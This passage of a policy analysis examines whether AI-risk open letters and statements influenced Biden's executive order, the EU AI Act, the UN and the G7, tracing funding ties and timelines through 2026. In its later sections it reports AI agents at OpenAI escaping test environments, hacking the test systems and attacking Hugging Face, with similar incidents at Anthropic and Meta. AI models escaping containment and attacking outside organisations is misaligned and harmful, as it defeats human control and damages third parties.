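| A 2022 document invited candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity | Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said it did not screen for such beliefs or pursue particular policies |
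| Fellows appeared to be helping to write AI bills | Blumenthal's and Senator Martin Heinrich's offices said the senators made their own decisions |
| RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 | RAND said the money had no bearing on its recommendations |
| Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which licensing might protect from competitors | Moskovitz said any profit would go to philanthropy, and Levine said such rules would burden the richest companies most |

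Critics thought the arrangement would distort policy even if everyone involved was sincere. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the 2022 blueprint and testified beside Matheny on 8 March, feared that Congress would regulate AI once and then lose interest, so that if it focused on distant risks, it might never address biased software.

Most of the fellows in Bordelon's article worked in Congress, which didn't write the order. Their jobs gave them access, but we would need drafts or emails to see whether they changed a senator's position. Zwetsloot argued that offices without their own experts would depend more on corporate lobbyists. If he was right, offices that took a Horizon fellow would often have relied on a company's advice instead.

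The practice also predated this network. In *Playing Both Sides* (2022), Ben Winters of the privacy group EPIC discussed an earlier Politico report that a foundation set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had indirectly paid staff in Biden's science office.

Documents published in 2026 are more relevant to the order. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny, while in the White House, recruited Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown research centre that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said that he followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff.

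Matheny left the White House in June 2022, so he recruited Buchanan at least nine months before the Pause letter. Buchanan, who believed that computing power was the key to AI policy, was working for the president before anyone signed either statement.

### Rival causes or one campaign?

The organisers of both statements had financial links to the same network. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022, according to Politico. Matsakis (2023) reports in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that it also provided part of the Future of Life Institute's funding. Shared funding alone does not show that the letters, the fellows and RAND's drafts were parts of a single plan.

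A common funder is weak evidence of a common plan. Levine said many of the grantees working on AI policy didn't particularly share Open Philanthropy's worries about catastrophe. The groups also wanted different things, since the Pause letter asked for a halt and the Extinction statement proposed no policy. Much better evidence would be emails showing that the organisers and RAND staff agreed on timing, or that a fellow sent one of the statements to a senator.

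Public warnings and advisers' drafts could have reinforced each other without any coordination. A famous warning can make a subject urgent, and an adviser who already has a draft can then supply the policy text. We can compare their importance by imagining what would have happened without each one.

The reporting duty would probably have been in the order even without the letters, because Buchanan would still have been in the White House, Matheny would have given his March testimony, and RAND would have had contacts among the people writing the order. If RAND and the officials recruited from CSET had not been involved, the White House would have had a public request to track computing power but fewer people who knew how to turn it into a legal requirement. Biden might well then have signed an order about fraud, discrimination and fake images, with weaker rules for the most capable models.

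This comparison suggests that the advisers did more than the letters to shape the order's most distinctive section. People worried about catastrophic AI probably did affect the order through testimony and drafting, but their best-known texts may have added little. A funder could have been right to support both the letters and the staffing, even if most of the results came from one of them.

The letters might have mattered more if the advisers faced resistance. A White House economist who thought reporting rules would burden American companies might have dropped the objection after seeing that those companies' leaders had signed the Extinction statement. According to Politico, officials responsible for the economy did worry about smothering the industry. Their comments on the drafts would show what, if anything, changed their minds.

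### The institute and its successor

On 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order, Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute, which would be part of NIST, while visiting London for the Bletchley summit. Buchanan said that the institute "came out of the executive order", while Araujo and colleagues judged that the British summit process had heavily influenced it. They can both be right, because the order gave NIST new work on testing and the summit gave the White House a reason to announce an institute that week, under nearly the same name as the British one.

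Neither explanation depends on the Extinction statement, except through any effect it had on Britain. NIST already had its risk framework and was an obvious place to put the work.

Biden appointed Elizabeth Kelly, who had worked on the order, to lead the institute. In June 2024 Buchanan said the institute's first guidance would cover tests for biological weapons risks, among other things, and that the institute would start testing companies' models that summer. The institute had no power to regulate. The compulsory reports went to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the government planned to base its questions to companies on the institute's guidance. The institute therefore had some indirect legal force for as long as the order lasted.

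DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that the House science committee wrote to NIST in December 2023 with concerns about the agency's AI safety work and how outside research from groups such as RAND might affect it. The connections that helped advocates put their ideas into the order also gave its opponents a reason to distrust the results.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In June his administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and kept it at NIST. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety efforts.

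Some results of the order were harder to undo. Buchanan said agencies had completed its tasks on time and estimated that the government had hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. The reporting duty was easier to undo because the Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but hadn't finished it when Trump took office.

By May 2026 the White House was again working with the leading companies on testing, and Axios attributed this to the growing abilities of their models. Trump called off the signing of an order that month after his former AI adviser David Sacks warned, according to Fortune (2026), that even voluntary tests could become licensing in practice. The White House published a revised order on 2 June.

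### What does a revoked order say about influence?

Biden's order lasted just under fifteen months before Trump cancelled it. This doesn't show that the statements had no influence on Biden, because any president can cancel a predecessor's order, and Trump might have cancelled this one however much the statements had shaped it. Biden used an executive order because Congress was still in the early stages of debating AI. In April 2024, RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider something more permanent.

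The revocation does count against the larger claim that the statements persuaded the American political class as a whole. If leaders of both parties had come to see AI as a danger comparable to nuclear war, Trump would have lost political support for removing the requirement to report safety tests, or would have kept that requirement and dropped the rest. Instead, the Republican platform had promised to revoke the order. Cruz attacked the tests as "woke" and a threat to free speech, which suggests that the warnings about extinction hadn't changed how he saw the issue.

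Buchanan told CSIS in December 2024 that the main ideas were "not particularly partisan" and predicted "far more continuity than not". Events in Trump's first year counted against that forecast, though the return to model testing in 2026 supported it somewhat. But the version that Trump nearly signed in May 2026 relied on voluntary tests, as Biden's July 2023 agreement with the companies had. Biden's executive order later made some of the promises in that agreement compulsory.

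## Did the statements change European law or international institutions?

The clearest official response to the Pause letter came from twelve members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who were working on the AI Act, a law the European Commission had proposed two years earlier. On 17 April 2023, less than three weeks after the Pause letter became widely known, they published an open letter promising rules for foundation models and asking for a global summit on AI.

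Their reply is better evidence of influence than a quotation in a speech, because they were writing a law, and they named the Pause letter and said what they would do next. But two of them had drafted rules of this kind before the letter appeared.

### The reply from twelve MEPs

In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, the MEPs wrote that they shared some of the Pause letter's concerns but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, that AI needed "significant political attention". The letter's main request, however, was for a pause, which the MEPs did not endorse.

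The signatories included Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. As the Act's rapporteurs, they led Parliament's work on it. The other ten ranged from Greens to right-wing conservatives, so the promise had support across much of Parliament's political spectrum.

Fox News reported that Tudorache said the call for a pause, "although unnecessarily alarmist", was "another signal we need to focus serious political attention on the issue". The word "another" suggests that the call was one of several influences. The MEPs' letter gives the same impression. They wrote that the arrival of powerful AI, and the public's access to it, had prompted them to "pause and reflect on our work" before mentioning the Pause letter.

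This is strong evidence that the Pause letter got the MEPs' attention, because they would be unlikely to have published this reply without it. Making the promise publicly also made it harder to drop. But the MEPs were getting other signals too. Italy had temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy, and The Next Web reported that France and Spain were investigating it. That month the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, published *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act* with several other experts. Two of them came from the DAIR Institute, which had accused the Pause letter of fearmongering, so critics of the letter wanted the Act to cover the same models.

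The MEPs asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit, but neither did. Rishi Sunak convened one at Bletchley Park, but the people who have described his decision credit company executives or the technology, not the MEPs. The Pause letter had not asked for a summit either, so the case that it led to the Bletchley Park summit through the MEPs is weak at both steps.

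### Rules that were older than the letter

The dates alone make the case that the Pause letter changed the AI Act look stronger than it is. Coulter and Mukherjee report in *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that Tudorache told Reuters in February 2023 that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. He added that he was "more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator". In April, however, he and his colleagues agreed on new rules for generative AI within 11 days, starting on the day they published their own letter.

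But Tudorache had changed course by the middle of March. On 14 March he and Benifei presented proposals for general-purpose AI, Meyer (2023) reported the next day in *Regulators are coming for OpenAI—but slowly*. The proposals would have required outside audits of a system's performance, predictability and safety, and made companies document any risks they could not reduce. The Pause letter can't have prompted the proposals, because it is dated eight days later. Nor can GPT-4, which came out the same day. ChatGPT is a much more likely cause.

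| Date | Text or event | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No rules for the underlying models |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council | Suggests that they may need separate treatment |
| May 2022 | France, chairing the Council | Proposes duties on accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and risk management |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Applies some high-risk rules, with details to follow |
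| 14 March 2023 | Rapporteurs' proposals | Outside audits and documentation of risks |
| 29 March 2023 | Pause letter becomes widely known | – |
| 17–27 April 2023 | MEPs negotiate a new draft | Adds disclosure of copyrighted training data |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Sets duties for all foundation models |
| December 2023 | Deal on the final law | Adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk" |

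The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had also acted before the Pause letter. In December 2022 it announced that certain requirements for high-risk systems would apply to general-purpose AI that could become part of such a system (Council of the EU, 2022). The Commission would work out how to apply them after a consultation. This was a cautious approach, but it meant that both of the EU's lawmaking bodies were already considering rules for general-purpose AI when the letter appeared.

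Parliament also kept some of the March wording. The rapporteurs had defined general-purpose AI as a system trained on "broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament's later definition of a foundation model, which PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* summarises, has the same three parts. The exact dates matter because the Pause letter called for auditing. Someone who compares the letter only with Parliament's work from April onwards could easily credit it with the idea of outside audits, which the rapporteurs already had.

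The main addition Reuters reported from the April negotiations was a duty to disclose copyrighted material used in training. Photographers and writers had asked for this, but the Pause letter had not. The agency Getty Images was already suing the maker of an image generator. The MEPs rejected a stricter proposal to make companies ask rights holders for permission.

The Extinction statement came too late to shape the position on the AI Act that the European Parliament published in June, because the negotiators had agreed on the main points in April. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* explains that Article 28b of that position introduced the term "foundation model" to the Act and set duties for these models regardless of their use.

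The claim that the Pause letter gave Parliament the idea of regulating general-purpose AI therefore fails its hoop test. The letter could still have made agreement easier. Tudorache told Reuters he was "positively surprised" by how readily the parties converged, and a famous warning might have discouraged sceptics from objecting. To test this, a researcher could compare what each party wanted in mid-March with what it accepted in late April. If the parties were already close in March, the letter could have done little to bring them together.

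### The Future of Life Institute in Brussels

The Future of Life Institute had been asking for these rules long before it published the Pause letter. It pointed out the gap in the Commission's proposal in August 2021, in a public consultation. In March 2022 Max Tegmark told a parliamentary hearing that general-purpose AI should meet the draft's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022). Two months later the institute published *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), which proposed wording for particular articles.

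That same month France proposed that developers of general-purpose AI should demonstrate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The institute's *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported this under the heading "France backs major FLI position". The proposal closely matches the institute's position, but Article 15 of the Commission's draft already covered all three requirements, so French officials could have taken them from there. The institute had held a workshop on the subject just before the French proposal, but it was for parliamentary assistants rather than French officials.

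Most other participants also thought the institute was effective in Brussels, though some worried that it drew attention to unlikely threats. NEWS.am, summarising a report in Politico, wrote that the institute had influenced some of the Act's most controversial parts and that Google and Microsoft had been on the losing side. Arts and Verschuren's method compares outside assessments like these with a group's own view.

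In October 2022 ten civil society organisations, including digital rights groups, joined the institute's call for duties on the developers of these systems, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), published a month before the Pause letter, reported that technology companies lobbied hard against such duties. The companies would not have lobbied so hard unless the rules were already a serious possibility.

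The Future of Life Institute may well have influenced the AI Act, but mostly through meetings, draft articles and alliances in 2021 and 2022, before it published its 2023 letter. Crediting the letter with all of the institute's influence would therefore overstate the letter's effect. As in Washington, people who worried about advanced AI seem to have achieved more by helping officials with the details than by publishing a letter.

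Risto Uuk, the institute's head of European policy, gives the letter no role in his history of these rules. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026), he writes that ChatGPT did not reveal the gap but made it "politically impossible to ignore". He mentions the institute's 2021 submission, so modesty about the institute's work can't explain why he left out the letter, its most famous publication.

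Suppose Uuk had a 60% chance of mentioning the letter if it had changed the rules, and a 20% chance if it had not. His silence would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and would lower the probability that the letter changed the rules from 50% to 33%. His silence may deserve less weight, because Uuk was arguing that European institutions had adapted sensibly to a new technology, and citing a letter that the rapporteur had called alarmist would not have helped his case.

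### The systemic-risk tier

The final law has one important feature that the proposals of December 2022 and March 2023 lacked, which is a set of stricter duties for the most capable models. On 28 November 2023 the Spanish officials then chairing the Council sent member states a compromise, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). It worked as follows:

1. A developer works out how much computing power it used to train a model and how many European businesses use it.
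2. If training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, the law presumes that it has a significant effect on the market.
3. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting either condition, but can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.
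4. If the Commission disagrees, the developer has to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyber-attacks.

The final Act lowered the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which is low enough to include GPT-4 by outside estimates.

This part of the law resembles the tracking that the Pause letter requested, and it came after the letter, so it passes the basic test of timing. But the draft threshold was the same number that President Biden had put in his executive order four weeks earlier, and the Europeans probably copied it. If so, the officials and RAND researchers who worked on the order influenced this part of the Act more than the Pause letter did.

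The draft also described systemic risk much more broadly than the two statements had. Its definition covered serious harm to products, capital, services and society, including risks to national security and public health, but did not mention extinction. The duties were also modest. The Council's chair described those for general-purpose models as "very limited", and developers could satisfy most of the duties through voluntary codes of practice. European AI companies had joined American ones in lobbying for lighter rules.

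According to his biography, Uuk helped shape the systemic-risk rules, so the institute may have influenced this part directly too. His emails to negotiators, and their notes from the autumn of 2023, could show whether anyone used either statement to defend the stricter duties against that lobbying. Without such records, the Pause letter remains a possible influence on the systemic-risk tier, but the American order is a more likely one.

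Nearly a thousand people and organisations took part in writing the code of practice, which came out in July 2025. The code is the nearest the EU came to the shared safety protocols that the Pause letter proposed. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Elon Musk had signed the Pause letter, but his company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security.

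On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. By then, officials were using language much closer to the 2023 warnings. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control among the large-scale harms that developers have to address, alongside cyber-attacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents.

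The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In early December, Bloomberg reported that the office was preparing its first formal cases against the two companies and could open them that month or in January (relayed in Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

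Constantin (2026) noted in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The agents had escaped from test environments, and the November 2023 draft left out research and development before a model's release. The dispute shows how far the Act differs from the Pause letter, whose main request was about training. A law built around that request would have applied to models while companies were still developing them.

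### Von der Leyen reads out the Extinction statement

Von der Leyen read the Extinction statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, six weeks before Sunak quoted it. In her *2023 State of the Union Address*, she introduced it as a warning from "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then proposed a global framework for AI with three parts, which she called guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

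The guardrails were the AI Act. Von der Leyen had promised a law on AI in 2019 and the Commission had proposed it in 2021, so she was using the statement symbolically, to support a decision already made. For innovation, she offered start-ups the use of European supercomputers to train their models, but a warning about extinction is unlikely to have prompted that offer.

Under governance, she proposed a newer idea, a global panel on AI's risks and benefits, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Scientists, technology companies and independent experts would take part. ANSA, the Italian news agency, reported the proposal together with the warning, so readers could easily assume that the warning led to the proposal.

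Von der Leyen's quotation is probably stronger evidence than Sunak's that the statement affected a leader's thinking about AI. Sunak was about to host a summit on extreme risks and needed an authority to cite. Von der Leyen was giving a long speech about Ukraine, farming, wind power and Chinese electric cars, and could have introduced AI with disinformation or privacy instead. She might have had a 30% chance of quoting the statement if it had shaped her view of the risks, and a 10% chance if it had not. That gives a likelihood ratio of three, twice the figure for Sunak, and would raise a reader's estimate that the statement shaped her view from 25% to 50%.

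But this is evidence about her framing, not about where she got the idea for a panel. The Extinction statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with climate change, and proposed no institution. In 2018, Canada and France had announced an international panel on AI inspired by the IPCC, which became the Global Partnership on AI two years later. The idea was therefore at least five years old, though the statement may have given her a reason to revive it.

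### From a proposed panel to Bengio's report

Seven weeks after the speech, governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a report on the science of AI risk. The UK asked Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) explains that a group of academics would summarise existing research without recommending policies, with advice from experts representing the participating countries. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and full editions of what became the International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

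This resembles von der Leyen's panel, but she wanted a body that included technology companies and covered AI's benefits as well as its risks. Academics wrote the British version, which dealt only with frontier AI. The UK government presented it as part of the commitments made at Bletchley, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also treats it as a result of the Bletchley summit. The EU took part in that agreement, so von der Leyen's speech may have contributed to it. Drafts of the summit documents from before and after 13 September would show whether the British already had the report in mind.

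Bengio, like Ian Hogarth at the British taskforce, was a signatory who got an important role, but not necessarily because he had signed. His Turing Award and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board would have qualified him without either statement. His signature may have been a disadvantage with governments that distrusted talk of extinction. The selection papers might show whether officials chose him for his concern about extreme risks, in spite of it, or without discussing it.

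However, his role could give the warnings a lasting effect. The Center for AI Safety wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts were worried. A report that sets out where scientists agree and disagree does this in more detail than a list of names, and officials who would ignore a campaign may read a document their own government helped commission. But such a report can also weaken a warning, because it has to include the views of experts who think the danger is remote.

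### The United Nations

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, referred to the developers' warnings sooner than von der Leyen did. On 12 June 2023 he told reporters that the loudest alarm about generative AI came from its developers, who had compared the danger with nuclear war. That comparison points to the Extinction statement, published less than two weeks earlier. On 18 July he told the UN Security Council that AI's creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks.

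Guterres used the statement to argue for international action. In October 2023 he appointed an advisory body on AI, which recommended an international scientific panel in September 2024. UN member states agreed that month to create one, and the General Assembly established a 40-member panel in August 2025.

However, Guterres had already announced in 2020 that he intended to create the advisory body, as part of a plan for international cooperation on digital technology. The Extinction statement can't have given him the idea, though it could have helped him carry it out three years later. The statement's connection to the scientific panel is even weaker. By August 2025, the proposal for the panel had gone through an advisory body and a long negotiation, and many governments wanted it for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as having more say over a technology that a few rich countries dominate.

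The statement probably strengthened Guterres's argument more than it influenced the design of either body. Within two weeks, he quoted the makers of the technology against those who thought regulation was premature. Only the diplomats who negotiated the resolutions could say whether this persuaded any member state.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, responded to generative AI before the Extinction statement appeared. At its summit in Hiroshima on 19–21 May 2023, its leaders told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on the technology. The leaders wanted to "immediately take stock" of its opportunities and challenges, according to IET's *G7 nations create working group to establish common AI standards*. By the end of October, the process had produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI.

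The Pause letter came early enough to have influenced the leaders, but their stated concerns differed from the letter's. They asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that studies economic policy, to contribute to the talks and look into disinformation. The OECD's (2023) summary of a May expert meeting describes manipulated content, such as deepfakes, as one of the biggest risks of generative AI. The Pause letter had also mentioned propaganda, but so had almost everyone writing about ChatGPT by then.

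In *Governance fix?* (2024), the political scientist Inga Ulnicane compared the G7 process, the OECD's reports and the British summit. She found that a few developed countries dominated the discussions, and that all three initiatives treated generative AI mainly as a matter of managing risk, with little attention to what the technology was for or who should decide. She calls this a "governance fix", by analogy with the technological fix, in which engineers offer a quick solution to a complicated social problem. In her view, governments assumed that experts could settle the rules quickly without involving the public.

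In *Governance fix for generative AI?*, a summary of the study, she writes that these initiatives framed the debate largely as one between existential and immediate risks. The two statements had helped make that division famous, so her finding fits the view that they affected how governments saw the problem. But she traces the controversy to the launch of ChatGPT, and her comparison was not designed to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the statements. Her three cases also overlapped in time and membership (Britain belonged to both the G7 and the OECD), so a shared framing could have spread from one to another.

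Ulnicane's criticism also applies to von der Leyen's panel, which would have consisted of scientists, companies and independent experts, with no obvious place for the public. If the statements did help to put experts at the centre of AI governance, that was partly because both relied on the authority of famous scientists and executives. A government that accepts a warning on that basis has an obvious reason to ask the same people what to do next.

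## Did later statements move governments, or did incidents?

No major AI accident preceded the 2023 statements, so the main other possible causes of policy change were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and private meetings with executives. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of some of its models during a test and that they had attacked another company. A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a letter asking the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down. Campaigners published four other prominent statements between September 2025 and November 2026, three of them before the attack. We can use these cases to examine whether governments respond to warnings, to incidents, or only to warnings that follow an incident.

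### Five later statements

| Statement | Request | Signatories | Official response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 22 September 2025 | An enforceable international agreement, by the end of 2026, on what AI must never do | More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates | Two days later, President Trump's science adviser told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralised global governance of AI | No agreement by early December 2026 |
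| Statement on Superintelligence, 22 October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and, later, more than 100,000 others | No government imposed a ban | In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Keep humans in charge of AI | About 40 organisations, including unions and religious groups | A congressman spoke at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in September | Two presidential directives on AI in June |
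| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,134 employees of AI companies at launch | Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September | A voluntary accord in September and a task force in October |
| Statement on Anthropic, 18 November 2026 | Its main claim is that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" | More than 1,000 people within a week, including Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |

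The last column gives the order of events, not their causes. A week after the red lines call, for example, California's governor signed a law requiring frontier AI developers to publish their safety plans, but legislators had passed the bill nine days before the call.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Pause letter, also organised the superintelligence statement. The statement's signatories ranged from Bannon, a former Trump strategist, to Susan Rice, who had worked for Presidents Obama and Biden. Despite this broad support, the administration moved in the opposite direction seven weeks later.

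*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) relied more on organisations than on famous names. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Future of Life Institute. Unlike most scientists who sign open letters, organisations like these have members to mobilise, and many also have lobbyists.

The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun their ability to understand or control the results. It asked Washington to help develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) stressed that the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI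 had officially endorsed it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The Extinction statement's organisers had used the same phrase to describe their own aim.

The November statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised, accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement appeared shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), so investors may have been as important an audience as governments.

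### When did the incidents happen?

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the most important incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the systems running the test, escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an unusually automated attack on 16 July. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July. Observers told Booth that this was the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long feared, and many called it a "warning shot".

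*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported on 26 August that OpenAI had missed signs, weeks before the breach, that its models were escaping from their test environments. Legislators could react only to what they knew, so the dates of disclosure matter more for a timing test than the dates of the escapes. By mid-September, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

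| Date in 2026 | Event in the US |
|---|---|
| 2 and 6 June | Trump issues an executive order and a memorandum on AI and security |
| By 27 June | Senator Bernie Sanders proposes that the government take a 50% stake in AI companies |
| 27 June | The press reports that the government has let companies and agencies use Anthropic's Mythos model after a block |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
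| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible; the press reports plans for US–China talks on AI |
| 23 July | Members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish Pacing the Frontier |
| 24 August | Representative Suhas Subramanyam seeks rules on containing models |
| Week of 7 September | News breaks of a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack |
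| 14 September | Trump calls fears about AI a "hoax" |
| 15–16 September | Representatives and advocacy groups write to congressional leaders |
| 29 September | AI executives visit the White House and sign a voluntary accord; Senator Ted Cruz blocks an AI safety bill |
| 4 October | Trump announces a task force on AI |

### Measures that came before the employees' letter

The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most capable models, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The bill's sponsors introduced it five days before the employees published their letter, so the claim that the letter produced the bill fails the hoop test that a cause must come before its effect.

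The Hugging Face attack can't explain the bill's content either. OpenAI disclosed its role only two days before the bill appeared, and the sponsors had taken the text from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. They may still have introduced the bill that week, or separated it from the broader proposal, because of the attack. Messages between their offices from 16 to 23 July would show whether they did.

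The letter may not have been a reaction to the attack. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) correctly reported that the employees' call came after OpenAI's security incident. But collecting 1,134 signatures takes time, and the letter does not mention Hugging Face. The organisers may have written it before 21 July and then published it when more people were ready to listen.

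Baeza Garcia's *US and China reportedly set to have AI talks in September* (2026) described plans for the talks a week before the letter called for an international effort. In September, Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. Comparing the letter's request only with later events would make that agreement look like a success for the letter.

The White House had also become more cautious before the summer's incidents were public. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes how the administration first left companies fairly free to act, then issued the two June directives. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dealt largely with cybersecurity. It required officials to coordinate the search for software flaws with AI companies and to hire more security specialists.

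Mythos is a more likely cause of these measures than the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Anthropic had restricted the model in April because it could hack into computer systems, and the order addressed that problem. The government went further with Mythos itself. According to Zimmermann's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick approved access after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The same page mentions Sanders's proposal for public ownership, so that proposal also came before the July attack was public and before the employees' letter.

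### Measures that came after it

The letter came early enough to have influenced every measure from August onwards, so those measures need a different test. If the letter influenced them, they should resemble its proposals, or the officials responsible for them should have discussed it.

Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in early August the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, while legislators complained of an "ad-hoc" strategy. The letter, the attack or the companies' wish to keep their federal contracts could have prompted these measures, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell which.

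The accord of 29 September is easier to compare with the letter. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes its principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", though it adds that laws might make sense later. The employees had argued almost the opposite, that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei, who had signed the letter, was at the White House lunch that day, so the administration had heard from at least one signatory but still chose self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with companies instead of regulating them.

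That day Trump also signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Politico described this as a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). If those calls prompted the order, the warnings only led the government to try to improve the technology's image.

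The October task force has a broader purpose. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) quotes Trump's aim of ensuring that America "continues to lead the World" in AI while protecting Americans' interests. The members would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that they have 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities, and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The task force could take up the employees' request, but its announced purpose also fits many other explanations for its creation, including the attack and the pressure on Trump to show that he was acting.

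### What reasons did lawmakers give?

| Lawmaker | Action | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Ten representatives, led by Don Beyer | Asked House leaders to take up AI bills immediately | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and companies' risky testing |
| Representative Suhas Subramanyam | Sought containment rules in the FRONTIER Act | The Hugging Face attack |
| Senator Josh Hawley | Investigated the attack and called for compulsory testing | The attack, allegations about AI's risks, and national security |
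| Senator Andy Kim | Supported Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill | Recent incidents, and the steps some companies had taken in response |
| Senator Brian Schatz | Co-sponsored Warner's bill | Companies about to sell shares would put profit before safety |
| Senator Ted Cruz | Blocked Warner's bill | Too much power for officials, conflicting state laws and competition with China |

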